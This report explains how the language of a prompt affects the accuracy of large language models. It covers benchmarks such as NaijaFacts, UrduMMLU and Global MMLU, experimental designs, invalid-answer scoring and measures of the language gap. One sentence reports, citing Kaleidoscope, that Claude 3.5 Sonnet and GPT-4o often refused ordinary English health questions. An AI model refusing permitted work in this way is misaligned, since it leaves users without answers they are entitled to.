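# How the Language of a Prompt Changes the Accuracy of Large Language Models

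## What the prompt-language gap is

A large language model is a computer program that replies to text with text. It accepts questions in almost any written language, but its answers are more reliable in some languages than in others. It can answer a question correctly in English and get the same question wrong in a language with little text online, such as Hausa or Urdu. The prompt language is the language someone uses to question the model. The language gap is the model's accuracy in English minus its accuracy in another language on the same questions, in percentage points.

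*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models on a hundred questions about Nigerian population and health statistics in five languages, including English and Hausa. The correct answer to one question about the Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey (NDHS), a national household survey, is 15 to 49 years.

| Language | Question | Models correct, of eight |
|---|---|---|
| English | What age range was used for all women interviewed in the 2024 NDHS? | 8 |
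| Hausa | Wane adadin shekarun matan Nageriya aka yi wa tambayoyi a NDHS 2024? | 6 |
| Urdu | نائجیریا کے 2024 کے آبادی و صحت سروے میں کس عمر کی خواتین سے سوالات پوچھے گئے؟ | not tested |

(The English wording is slightly shortened. NaijaFacts does not include Urdu, so the last row only shows how the question would look in Urdu.) Two models that gave the right age range in English gave a wrong one in Hausa, even though the answer is little more than a pair of numbers in either language. One question is weak evidence, because a model's output can vary by chance between runs. Across all 100 Nigerian questions, the eight models scored about 20% on average in English and 15% in Hausa.

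### How a model learns from text

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model's only task is to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text, most of it from the web. A token is a short string of characters. A common word may be one token, while a rarer word breaks into several. Hausa and Urdu text usually breaks into more tokens than the same text in English, which is one suspected cause of the gap. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows more probable next time. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 300 billion tokens.

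All of a pre-trained model's ability in Hausa comes from the Hausa text in its training data and from cross-lingual transfer, in which the model uses knowledge or skills learned mainly from text in one language to work in another.

After pre-training, a model only continues text, and it may well follow a question with more questions. So in the second stage, developers train it on examples of requests paired with good replies, and often on people's judgements of which of two replies is better, until it reliably does what a user asks. These examples are also written in particular languages. N-ATLaS, a small model adapted for Nigerian languages, was trained on roughly 200,000 examples in each of Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, according to the developers' documentation, which Afolabi and colleagues cite.

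Researchers compare models using a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Accuracy is the percentage of questions a model gets right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got 28 of the hundred Nigerian questions right in English and 21 in Hausa, a language gap of 7 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 got 28 and 29, a gap of minus 1, which on a test of this size is no evidence that it works better in Hausa. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but NaijaFacts requires free-text answers. Afolabi and colleagues therefore used Claude Opus 5, one of the eight models under test, to judge whether answers such as "Shekaru 15 zuwa 49" matched the key.

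A low score in Hausa shows a language gap only if the models do better on the same questions in English. When asked in English, the eight models averaged 49 to 50% on questions about the United Kingdom and the United States, but 20% on matching questions about Nigeria. Most of the Nigerian figures they got wrong in Hausa were ones they also got wrong in English, so those errors don't add to the gap.

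### High-resource and low-resource languages

A high-resource language has a lot of digital text and many labelled datasets, which are collections where people have marked the right answers for training and testing models. A low-resource language has little of either. The usual reference for this distinction is *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts languages into six classes. It measures unlabelled text by the number of Wikipedia pages and labelled data by the number of datasets in two large catalogues.

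| Class | Joshi and colleagues' name | Data available | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | virtually none | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | Hopefuls | a small set of labelled data | 19 | 0.3 billion | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | Rising Stars | strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
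| 4 | Underdogs | much text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | Winners | abundant text and labelled data | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

The table covers about 2,500 languages. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) counts 6,420, and most of those missing from the table would presumably fall into class 0.

The cutoff for "low-resource" is a convention. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) follows a usage that puts most low-resource languages in classes 0 to 3, while Joshi and colleagues, in one of their analyses, compare classes 0 to 2 with the rest. The classes are also six years old, and they describe Wikipedia and dataset catalogues, which are only a proxy for the text any particular model was trained on.

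A language's number of speakers is a poor guide to its class. Joshi and colleagues credit Dutch with about 29 million native speakers and Somali with about 18 million. Dutch had 1.6 times as many speakers but more than 360 times as many Wikipedia articles (2 million against 5,500). The catalogues listed 69 datasets that included Dutch and 2 that included Somali.

The amount of training text available in a language depends on how much people publish online in it. That depends on wealth, internet access and the language of schools and offices at least as much as on how many people speak the language at home. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026), while some languages of poorer countries have hundreds of millions of speakers but little text online. Educated speakers may also do their specialist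 writing in English. Mohit Chandra, who researches language models in healthcare, told Scientific American in *Chatbots Struggle to Answer Medical Questions in Widely Spoken Languages* that most medical education is in English, even in countries where few people speak it at home. *Structural Silence* (2026) argues that the imbalance reinforces itself, because more text produces better models, which attract the users and investment that fund further work on the same languages.

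### Hausa and Urdu

About 58 million people speak Hausa as a first language and another 36 million as a second, mainly in Nigeria and Niger. Like Arabic, it belongs to the Afro-Asiatic family. Most Hausa writing today uses boko, a Latin alphabet that became official in 1930, so Hausa shares most of its letters with English, though little of its vocabulary. An older Arabic-based script, ajami, survives in Islamic schools and religious literature. Hausa is scarce online. Afolabi and colleagues report that Hausa and the three other Nigerian languages in NaijaFacts have ten to a thousand times fewer Wikipedia articles than high-resource languages with as many speakers. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026), a speech collection that labels its languages by Joshi class, puts Hausa in class 2.

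Urdu has more speakers and more text. About 78 million people speak it as a first language and 168 million as a second. It is the national language of Pakistan, where English is also official, and one of the recognised languages of India. *OpenBibleTTS* puts it in class 3, so it counts as low-resource under the wider convention but not the narrower one. In everyday speech, Urdu is so close to Hindi that linguists often treat the two as standard forms of a single language, Hindustani. But Urdu is written right to left in a Perso-Arabic script, while Hindi is written in Devanagari. A model could in principle draw on its Hindi training text to answer in Urdu, but only if training has linked the same words across the two scripts. Many people also type Urdu in Latin letters, and a benchmark in the standard script doesn't measure how a model handles those messages.

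### Where language enters a query

"Asking in Hausa" can mean several things, because the language can vary in four places. These are the instructions, which tell the model what to do; the content it has to understand, which is the question plus any passage or answer options; the reasoning steps that many models write out before they answer; and the answer itself.

The four need not match. In the main NaijaFacts test, the prompt gave a short English instruction to answer in Hausa without explanation, followed by a question in Hausa. Afolabi and colleagues then changed one word of the instruction to ask for an answer in English. Average accuracy on the Hausa questions changed by less than a point, which suggests that the difficulty was not in putting a known answer into Hausa.

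Changing only the language of the instructions can have just as little effect. In *UrduMMLU* (2026), a benchmark of Urdu questions on subjects from science to the humanities, switching the instructions from English to Urdu raised accuracy by 0.22 points for Gemini-3.5-Flash and lowered it by 1.12 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The paper calls this an effect of "prompt language", although the questions stayed in Urdu. A reader who took the phrase to include the questions would wrongly conclude that these models are as accurate in Urdu as in English.

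The effect of the question's language can also depend on the language of the answer. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) varies the two separately. In one comparison, asking the question in English raised accuracy by 21 points when the answer was also in English, but by 12 when the answer was in another language. The language of the reasoning has to be controlled separately. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) does this by adding one sentence to the instructions, naming the language in which the model should write every step. For one set of yes-or-no questions, it asks for the steps in the target language and the final word in English, which makes the answers easy to check by rule.

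Sometimes a model answers in a different language from the prompt. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a case study of Hausa, a base model was asked a short factual question in Hausa and replied entirely in Chinese.

### Accuracy, fluency and opinion

That question was *Mene DAHU?*, "What is dahu?" Dahu is a Hausa food made from millet. Another version of the model described an organisation that protects animals, in fluent Hausa, and still received a high mark for quality and the label "helpful". When asked to name the emir of Kano, one version gave a wrong name in a fluent, direct answer and received the same mark and label. A reader who judged by the quality of the Hausa would have trusted both answers.

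A model can be more fluent in one language and more accurate in another. When the developers of N-ATLaS had people rate its output, the raters preferred its Igbo to its Yorùbá. Afolabi and colleagues found that it answered 6% of questions about Nigerian statistics correctly in Igbo and 8% in Yorùbá. The difference is only two questions, but the results give no sign that better Igbo came with more accurate answers. An accuracy test also counts a clumsy sentence as correct if it contains the right number.

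Other differences between languages involve no error. In *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026), three models wrote stories to the same seven titles in Urdu and in English. The ratio of male to female characters was 3.7 to 1 in the Urdu stories and 0.4 to 1 in the English ones. That difference may well matter to a publisher or a teacher, but it isn't a difference in accuracy, because a story has no correct answer. Similarly, when asked for an opinion, such as whether grown children should live with their parents, a model may lean one way in Urdu and another in English without being more accurate in either.

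Ratings of answer quality also vary by language, but they mix correctness with detail and usefulness, so they cannot stand in for accuracy, which is the subject of the rest of this report. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), a judge model consistently scored answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew below answers in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. To check whether the judge was simply marking down Hindi, the researchers translated some answers between English and Hindi in both directions. The English answers scored higher even after translation into Hindi, so the Hindi answers were evidently weaker in content.

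### Where the question came from

The imbalance between English and other languages was already clear in GPT-3. Brown and colleagues reported that 93% of the model's training text, by word count, was English. GPT-3 also translated into English far better than out of it. On a standard measure of overlap with human translations, it scored 39.5 from Romanian into English and 21.0 from English into Romanian. They suspected that the weakness came from the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, which they had reused from an earlier, almost entirely English model. *On the Multilingual Capabilities of Very Large-Scale English Language Models* (2021), an early outside test, questioned GPT-3 entirely in Catalan, which made up about 0.018% of its training words.

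Once ChatGPT had brought such models to the general public, the gap became a practical worry. Jin, Chandra and colleagues (2023), in *Better to Ask in English*, took 2,070 English health questions with expert answers, machine-translated them into Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, and put every version to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The instructions stayed in English and named the language for the reply. GPT-3.5 then compared each of its own answers with the expert's and chose one of four labels. Added up over the three question sets, the counts are:

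| GPT-3.5's answer, against the expert's | English | Spanish | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More comprehensive and appropriate | 1,857 | 1,651 | 1,599 | 1,124 |
| Less comprehensive and appropriate | 119 | 237 | 242 | 586 |
| Neither similar nor contradictory | 83 | 153 | 163 | 249 |
| Contradictory | 11 | 29 | 66 | 111 |

Answers fell short of the top label 10% of the time in English and 46% of the time in Hindi, but most of that difference comes from less detailed answers. The last row comes closest to measuring accuracy. Its rate rises from 0.5% in English to 5.4% in Hindi, a tenfold increase from a very low base. The grading is the study's weak point because GPT-3.5 marked its own answers in the languages where its competence was in doubt. Medical experts checked a sample of 103 answers per language, but Jin and colleagues could recruit only two experts for each batch in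 Chinese and one in Hindi. Chandra, a co-lead author of the study, also told Scientific American that faulty translation of the questions could account for some of the errors.

All three languages are in the top two of Joshi's resource classes, so none was low-resource. If GPT-3.5 did this much worse in Hindi, there was strong reason to expect low accuracy in lower-resource languages such as Hausa. Three years later, the size of the gap depends heavily on the model. On the British and American questions in NaijaFacts, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 keep nearly all of their English accuracy when the question is asked in a Nigerian language, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 keep about a third.

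## Deciding which part of the prompt to change

Translating the instructions and translating the question are separate experiments, even when papers call both "prompting in Urdu". A researcher has to vary the two independently to tell their effects apart.

### The two-by-two design

The instructions and the content can each be in either of two languages, so every prompt has four versions. In the labels below, the first letter stands for the instruction language and the second for the content language.

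| | Content in English | Content in Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in English | EE: Choose the correct answer. What is the capital of Pakistan? | EU: Choose the correct answer. پاکستان کا دارالحکومت کون سا شہر ہے؟ |
| Instructions in Urdu | UE: درست جواب منتخب کریں۔ What is the capital of Pakistan? | UU: درست جواب منتخب کریں۔ پاکستان کا دارالحکومت کون سا شہر ہے؟ |

The researcher runs one model on all four versions of the same questions and subtracts one accuracy from another. In an invented example, the accuracies are 90% for EE, 80% for EU, 87% for UE and 79% for UU.

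| Comparison | What differs | What it isolates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EE − EU | content | the content gap under English instructions | 10 points |
| UE − UU | content | the content gap under Urdu instructions | 8 points |
| EE − UE | instructions | the cost of Urdu instructions on English questions | 3 points |
| EU − UU | instructions | the cost of Urdu instructions on Urdu questions | 1 point |
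| EE − UU | both | the combined difference | 11 points |

The combined difference of 11 points is the sum of a content step and an instruction step, but the size of each step depends on which part is translated first. Translating the question first gives 10 points for content and 1 for instructions. Translating the instructions first gives 3 points for instructions and 8 for content. The two splits differ because Urdu instructions lower this model's accuracy less when the question is also in Urdu. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it is the reason to publish all four accuracies rather than a single "effect of language".

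*Beyond English* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) ran a larger version of the design on GPT-3.5 and other models of its generation. It divided the prompt into instructions, content, worked examples and output, and tried each part in English and in the source language, which made 8 combinations without examples and 16 with them. It then calculated how strongly each part's language correlated with the score across all the combinations.

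One task was to list the people, places and organisations named in a Hausa text. The language of the instructions hardly mattered (a correlation of −0.04), but scores were clearly better when the text stayed in Hausa (0.30). Translation errors may explain this apparent reversal of the language gap, because the English texts were machine translations and the researchers translated English answers back into Hausa before marking them. A name could go wrong at either step.

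Their Urdu results show how an average over language combinations can mislead. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, instruction language and content language each had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.01 for each). But judging from their scores, GPT-3.5 got roughly 44% right when the whole prompt was in Urdu and 52% when it was in English.

Translation can also remove something the model needs. In *CulturALL* (2026), a benchmark of culturally grounded tasks in 14 languages, accuracy was 36.40% on English translations of the prompts, about 8 points lower than on the originals. EE − EU therefore measures the content gap only if both versions of a question are equally clear and difficult.

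### Urdu questions under two sets of instructions

*UrduMMLU*, which appeared in June 2026, fills the two cells with Urdu content. It has 26,389 multiple-choice questions in 26 subjects, nearly all first written in Urdu for Pakistani secondary-school students. About half came from exam-practice websites that publish the answers. The rest came from exam papers without an answer key, so two annotators answered each question independently, and the developers kept a question only if both chose the same option and neither raised a problem.

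The developers then ran 30 models twice, once with English instructions and once with Urdu ones. For the Urdu version, they translated the directions and the labels for subject, level and question, but left the question itself and its four options unchanged. Both versions required the same two-line reply, beginning with the English words "Answer key:", so that one program could read every answer.

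| Model | English instructions | Urdu instructions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 90.23% | 90.45% | +0.22 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 83.04% | 83.07% | +0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.45% | 81.33% | −1.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.94% | 84.32% | +3.38 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 76.49% | 76.49% | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.05% | 48.81% | −2.24 |
| Alif-1.0-8B | 34.55% | 28.62% | −5.93 |

Gemini's gain amounts to 58 questions out of 26,389. English has no general advantage here. Of the 29 models that ran with the same settings both times, 19 did better with Urdu instructions, nine did worse and one scored the same.

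The exceptions are harder to explain. About half of GPT-5.4's extra correct answers were in Urdu literature, where its accuracy rose from 57.91% to 65.86%. Urdu instructions might help with Urdu poetry, but it is less obvious why they would help with mathematics, where the model's score also rose, from 92.81% to 99.20%. Perhaps the model did more reasoning before it answered, although the developers report the same settings for both runs.

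Qwen3-8B's loss came entirely from literature, where its score fell from 30.77% to 17.36%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Its total over the other subjects rose. When the developers added one worked example to the prompt, the model scored 50.30% with English instructions and 51.91% with Urdu ones, so Urdu instructions no longer lowered its score. With five examples, scores under the two instruction languages differed by at most 0.72 points for all four models in that test.

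Qwen3.6-35B-A3B showed the biggest gain in the results, scoring 69.50% with English instructions and 75.25% with Urdu ones. The gain isn't a language effect, because the model's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering, was on only for the Urdu run. The developers published both scores but excluded the difference from their conclusions about language. A related model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran with matched settings and gained 0.48 points. A reader who missed the table's footnote could easily have reported that Urdu instructions add almost six points.

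Differences between subjects are far larger than any of these effects. Under Urdu instructions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 97.36% of the science and mathematics questions correctly, but only 67.30% of the humanities questions, which are mostly about Urdu literature, the Urdu language and Islamic studies. Many models scored 25 to 40 points lower in the humanities. Even Gemini-3.5-Flash dropped from 97.75% to 85.49%. Literature was the hardest of the large humanities subjects. Gemini scored 80.76% on it and DeepSeek 54.62%, though both scored above 91% in Islamic studies.

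Language alone does not explain that deficit, since the science questions were in Urdu too. The models may have seen less text about Urdu literature in training. The literature questions may also be harder, or their answer keys less reliable. The developers say their design cannot separate these explanations.

It also cannot measure the gap between Urdu and English content, because the questions have no English version and the EE and UE cells are therefore empty. Gemini scores 90% in Urdu, but its score in English could be 91% or 97%. Translating the questions would fill the missing cells for chemistry or economics, but a question about Urdu grammar or the metre of a couplet may have no English equivalent, so the content gap may be undefinable for part of the benchmark.

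### When an unreadable answer looks like a language effect

*UrduMMLU* counts an output as invalid if no answer can be read from it, and marks it wrong. This explains the paper's most dramatic result, in which the small multilingual model BLOOMZ-3B scored 28.72% with English instructions but 7.40% with Urdu ones. Its invalid answers rose from 6.5% with English instructions to 74.2% with Urdu ones.

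Overall accuracy is the share of readable answers multiplied by the accuracy among them:

- English instructions: 0.935 × 30.7% = 28.7%
- Urdu instructions: 0.258 × 28.7% = 7.4%

Among readable answers, accuracy fell by only about 2 points. If it had stayed at 30.7%, the overall score would still have fallen to 7.9% because fewer answers were readable. More than nine-tenths of the fall therefore came from formatting errors. Accuracy among readable answers was close to the 25% expected from guessing in both cases, so the model had shown little knowledge that it could lose.

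The same calculation works for the other large drops in accuracy. Among the 29 models with matched settings, the five whose accuracy dropped most were also the only five that gave more than 10% invalid answers under Urdu instructions.

| Model | Invalid answers, English → Urdu instructions | Change in accuracy, all answers | Change in accuracy, readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-3B | 6.5% → 74.2% | −21.3 | −2.0 |
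| BLOOMZ-1.7B | 2.5% → 24.7% | −6.4 | +0.4 |
| Alif-1.0-8B | 0.6% → 12.6% | −5.9 | −2.0 |
| BLOOMZ-7B | 11.1% → 34.5% | −5.9 | +1.6 |
| Qalb-1.0-8B | 0% → 11.3% | −3.3 | +0.7 |

Developers adapted Alif and Qalb specifically for Urdu, so it is odd to find them here. Their invalid outputs suggest that they had trouble recognizing the prompt as a test question. Given a mathematics question with four options, Qalb replied that the question was unclear and asked the user to restate it. On a chemistry question, Alif repeated the description of its role from the instructions. BLOOMZ-7B wrote the word "Question:" dozens of times.

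Accuracy among readable answers is also biased, because it is calculated on different questions in each run. BLOOMZ-3B gave about 24,700 readable answers under English instructions and 6,800 under Urdu ones, and the smaller set of questions may be easier or harder. Comparing only the questions with a readable answer in both runs would be fairer. For someone who wants to use the model, though, the low overall score is the right measure, because a reply that repeats "Question:" is no help. A study needs to report both figures and the invalid-answer rate.

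Invalid answers can also exaggerate a real difference. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) tests eight models on science and mathematics questions with images in six Indian languages, three of them Indo-Aryan (the family that includes Hindi and Urdu) and three Dravidian (the main family of southern India). One model, Aya-Vision-8B, gave no readable answer 54.3% of the time in the Dravidian languages and 21.9% in the Indo-Aryan ones. When the researchers marked those outputs wrong, the model lost 13.2 points more accuracy in the Dravidian languages, and about two-thirds of that difference depended on this scoring choice. Among readable answers alone, seven of the eight models still did worse in the Dravidian languages.

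This problem is most likely in languages where a researcher already expects low accuracy. *Kaleidoscope* (2025), a collection of exam questions with images, found that unanswered questions were concentrated in languages with less data and in non-Latin scripts. It also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o often failed to answer English questions on health, which the paper attributes to the companies' content policies. Refusals like these bias the comparison the other way, because they lower the English score and make the gap look smaller than it is.

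Sometimes the marking program marks a correct answer wrong. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) examined a widely used set of translated mathematics problems on which models appeared to do consistently worse outside English. Most of the gap disappeared once they standardised how they extracted answers and corrected errors in the translations.

### Where the instruction language seems to matter

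Three studies from 2026 vary the instruction language while leaving the content alone, and they reach different conclusions.

English instructions clearly improved accuracy on a medical exam. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Strasser, Anschuetz and colleagues, 2026) used 114 practice questions for the Swiss licensing exam, professionally translated into German, French and Italian. Five models answered every question ten times per condition, with instructions either in English or in the language of the question. English instructions multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.81. At the study's average accuracy of about 75%, that is roughly the difference between 70% and 81%. But the two strongest models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, did about equally well either way. The two Llama models did worst, especially when their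 instructions were in French or Italian.

Part of that advantage may come from the reply format. Strasser and colleagues limited replies to ten tokens, so a model that began with "Die richtige Antwort auf die Frage lautet" ("The correct answer to the question is") could run out of room before it reached the answer letter. They report no invalid-answer rate, so there is no way to tell how often this happened. They also took questions that the two strongest models had got wrong and asked them again in German, this time with room for an explanation. GPT-4o missed 12 with English instructions and 11 with German ones, while Claude missed 13 with English instructions and 8 with German ones. These results cover very few questions, but they show no sign of an English advantage.

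*The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (Lai and Li, 2026) found that the language of the instructions had no meaningful effect on translation quality. GPT-5.2 translated four editorials from the Spanish newspaper El País into Chinese, following instructions in Chinese, Spanish or English. Each language had four styles of instruction, which made 48 translations. Two professional translators marked the errors and agreed on a score out of ten for each translation. The averages were 8.20 for Chinese instructions and 8.33 for both Spanish and English. The difference of 0.13 is little more than the penalty for one minor error. Telling the model its role, the publication and the intended readers had a larger effect, raising the average from 7.84 to 8.66. The instruction language barely affected even this demanding task, but four articles and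 one model can't rule out a small effect, and the scores measure translation quality rather than accuracy.

*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the third study, again favours English instructions. It describes everyday situations and asks which of 14 emotions a person would feel. Native speakers of each of seven languages supplied the answers, so the correct answer to the same scene can differ between, for example, Japanese and Arabic. Comparing scores across content languages therefore doesn't isolate the effect of language, but instruction languages can still be compared fairly on the same content. English instructions generally did best for the two models compared this way, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-VL-8B. On Japanese scenes with images, Gemma3-27B scored 44.14% with English instructions, 39.30% with Arabic and 30.46% with Japanese.

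Dai and colleagues suggest that models rely on English because so much of their training text is English, and that matching the languages may bring out cultural stereotypes, but they test neither idea. The first idea does not explain why Arabic instructions beat Japanese ones on Japanese scenes, and a poor translation of the Japanese instructions would produce the same result. If the instructions contained the list of emotions, translating them would also have changed the options, because words such as "awe" and "contentment" do not have exact equivalents in every language. Each language has 400 scenes with images, so every score should be a multiple of 0.25%, but none of the three is. Some answers were apparently left out of the count, possibly because they were unreadable.

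Differences in model strength cannot fully explain the disagreement. If stronger models can follow instructions in any major language, that would fit the results for GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini, as well as the weak Llama results on the medical exam. But *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models on questions in five languages, including Hindi, and found that general instructions placed before each question worked very slightly worse in English than in the question's language. The study used 1,000 different sets of instructions, so one clumsy translation could not have decided the result, whereas the medical exam used a single wording per language.

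The effect of the instruction language depends on the task as well as the model. Llama-3.1-8B gained half a point from Urdu instructions in *UrduMMLU*. In *How and Where to Translate?* (2025), where models had to identify what a user wanted, it lost accuracy whenever the researchers put any part of the prompt into Hindi or French. Models based on BLOOMZ often gained from that change, but three of the four BLOOMZ models in *UrduMMLU* did much worse with Urdu instructions.

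One possible reason is that some instructions have to convey more than others. A model can easily infer "Choose A, B, C or D" from the layout of the question, but not a list of emotions or a set of marking criteria. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), which uses models to grade answers in languages including Spanish and Basque, found that leaving the grading criteria in English was sufficient and often better than translating them. In the older tests by Mondshine and colleagues, English instructions were associated with better summaries in Uzbek, Persian, Nepali and Azerbaijani (correlations of −0.30 to −0.42), but the instruction language made little difference when the model only had to say how two sentences were related.

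Worked examples and other context can convey what the instructions don't, as the recovery of Qwen3-8B suggests. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) reports a similar reversal in models that matched social media posts to existing fact-checks. When the prompt gave only instructions, Gemma3 12B did better with English instructions, but under most of the other prompting methods it did better with instructions in the language of the post.

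None of these studies varies model strength, the content of the instructions and the reply format separately, so the explanation remains tentative. A good first step would be to rerun the medical exam with several wordings per language, a longer reply limit and a count of invalid answers. This would show how much of the English advantage comes from the language itself.

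## Choosing comparable questions and calculating the gap

*UrduMMLU* has no English version of its questions, so it cannot be used to calculate a language gap. A test that exists in both languages can be, but a translation mistake changes only the score on the translated version, and therefore changes the gap.

A parallel benchmark has the same questions in every language, usually translated from English. A native benchmark has questions first written in the language being tested, often for school exams or professional licences. With parallel questions, researchers can subtract a model's score in one language from its score in another, but the translations may contain errors and the subject matter was chosen for other readers, often American students. Native questions have natural wording and cover what local people need to know, but their scores can't be compared across languages in the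 same way. If a model scores 60% on a Pakistani exam and 75% on an American one, the 15-point difference can't be treated as a language gap, because the Pakistani exam may simply be harder. Native questions are better for judging whether a model is good enough to use in Urdu, and parallel questions are better for judging whether it would have done better in English.

Researchers can also start with questions originally written in other languages and translate them into English. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages and used GPT-5.5 to translate each one. Translation errors then lower the English score and make the gap look smaller.

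### Who wrote and translated the questions

Several parallel benchmarks are based on MMLU, an English collection of about 14,000 four-option questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) extended it to 42 languages in *Global MMLU*. They ran every question through Google Translate, then had professionals correct part of the output in four languages and volunteers in eleven. Volunteers may have edited very little in some of those eleven, since a language qualified with as few as 50 edited questions. For ten more languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, they used professional translations that OpenAI had released. The remaining 16, including Hausa, have only machine translation, and Urdu is not covered.

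*MMLU-Pro* (2024) is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, which lowers the expected score from guessing to about 10%. For *MMLU-ProX* (2025), Xuan, Yang and colleagues had language models translate it and experts check the translations for accuracy, terminology and cultural fit. The first release covered 13 languages, with neither Hausa nor Urdu. The current one covers 29 and includes Urdu. More than 30 experts spent over 400 hours checking 28 translations of roughly 12,000 questions each. This works out to about 14 hours per language, or four seconds per question, so the experts can have read only a sample carefully.

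Two sets of tests in African languages relied on human translators. *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024) tests inference, school mathematics and general knowledge in 17 languages, including Hausa. *Uhura* (Bayes, Azime and colleagues, 2024) covers six, again including Hausa. Bayes, Azime and colleagues recruited professional translators through Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages, and a coordinator for each language reviewed the work. *Uhura*'s two question sets are ARC-Easy, taken from science exams for children aged about 8 to 13, and TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions. Translators could skip questions they found impossible to translate, and ARC-Easy ended up with 452 questions in Hausa, 509 in Northern Sotho and 300 in Zulu. A careful comparison would therefore use only the questions that exist in all the languages.

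In *UrduBench*, Shafique, Mehboob and colleagues (2026) translated four English tests of mathematics, common sense and science into Urdu. Four translation systems each produced a version, GPT-5.1 chose among them or combined them, and native speakers made the final selection.

The native benchmark *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) contains 197,243 questions from local exams in 44 languages, including Urdu but not Hausa. Native speakers checked the 60% that were newly collected, and the rest came from existing benchmarks. *MILU* (2024), also a native benchmark, draws on Indian exams in English and ten Indian languages, but not Urdu.

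| Benchmark | Source of the questions | Translation or checking | Hausa | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global-MMLU | English (MMLU) | machine, with human editing or translation in 25 languages | yes, machine only | no |
| MMLU-ProX | English (MMLU-Pro) | language models, then expert checks | no | yes, in the 29-language version |
| IrokoBench | English (three tests) | human translators | yes | no |
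| Uhura | English (ARC-Easy, TruthfulQA) | professional translators, then coordinators | yes | no |
| UrduBench | English (four tests) | several systems, then native speakers | no | yes |
| INCLUDE | local exams | native speakers checked new material | no | yes |
| MILU | Indian exams | mainly native questions | no | no |

No benchmark in the table covers both Hausa and Urdu, but readers can still compare the two gaps on the same questions. The mathematics problems in IrokoBench and UrduBench are translations of the same set, MGSM. *The Belebele Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which tests reading comprehension with the same questions in 122 language variants, includes both languages.

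### Four measures of one gap

In the formulas below, E is accuracy in English, L is accuracy in the other language and c is the accuracy expected from guessing, all written as fractions.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Point gap | E − L |
| Ratio to English | L / E |
| Ratio of error rates | (1 − L) / (1 − E) |
| Chance-adjusted accuracy | (a − c) / (1 − c), where a is either E or L |

Chance-adjusted accuracy is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a model that gets everything right.

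Two results that are now mainly of historical interest show how much the choice of measure matters. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 70.3% in English and 40.1% in Swahili on MMLU-ProX, with five worked examples in the prompt. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 99.5% in English and averaged 92.4% over the six African languages on the science questions in Uhura. (The text of the paper puts that gap at about 7.6, but the scores in its table give 7.1.)

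| | Qwen2.5-72B, ten options | o1-preview, four options |
|---|---|---|
| English accuracy | 70.3% | 99.5% |
| Accuracy in the other language or languages | 40.1% | 92.4% |
| Point gap | 30.2 | 7.1 |
| Ratio to English | 57% | 93% |
| Ratio of error rates | 2.0 | 15.2 |
| Chance-adjusted accuracy, English | 67.0% | 99.3% |
| Chance-adjusted accuracy, other | 33.4% | 89.9% |
| Chance-adjusted gap | 33.6 | 9.5 |

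Qwen's gap is more than four times as large as o1-preview's when measured in percentage points, but o1-preview's is larger when measured by the ratio of error rates, because Qwen's error rate doubles while o1-preview's rises about fifteenfold. A school that wants to know how many more of its pupils' questions a model will answer incorrectly in Swahili needs the gap in points. The ratio matters more to someone who relies on a model in English because it almost never fails, and who assumes the same will be true in Hausa.

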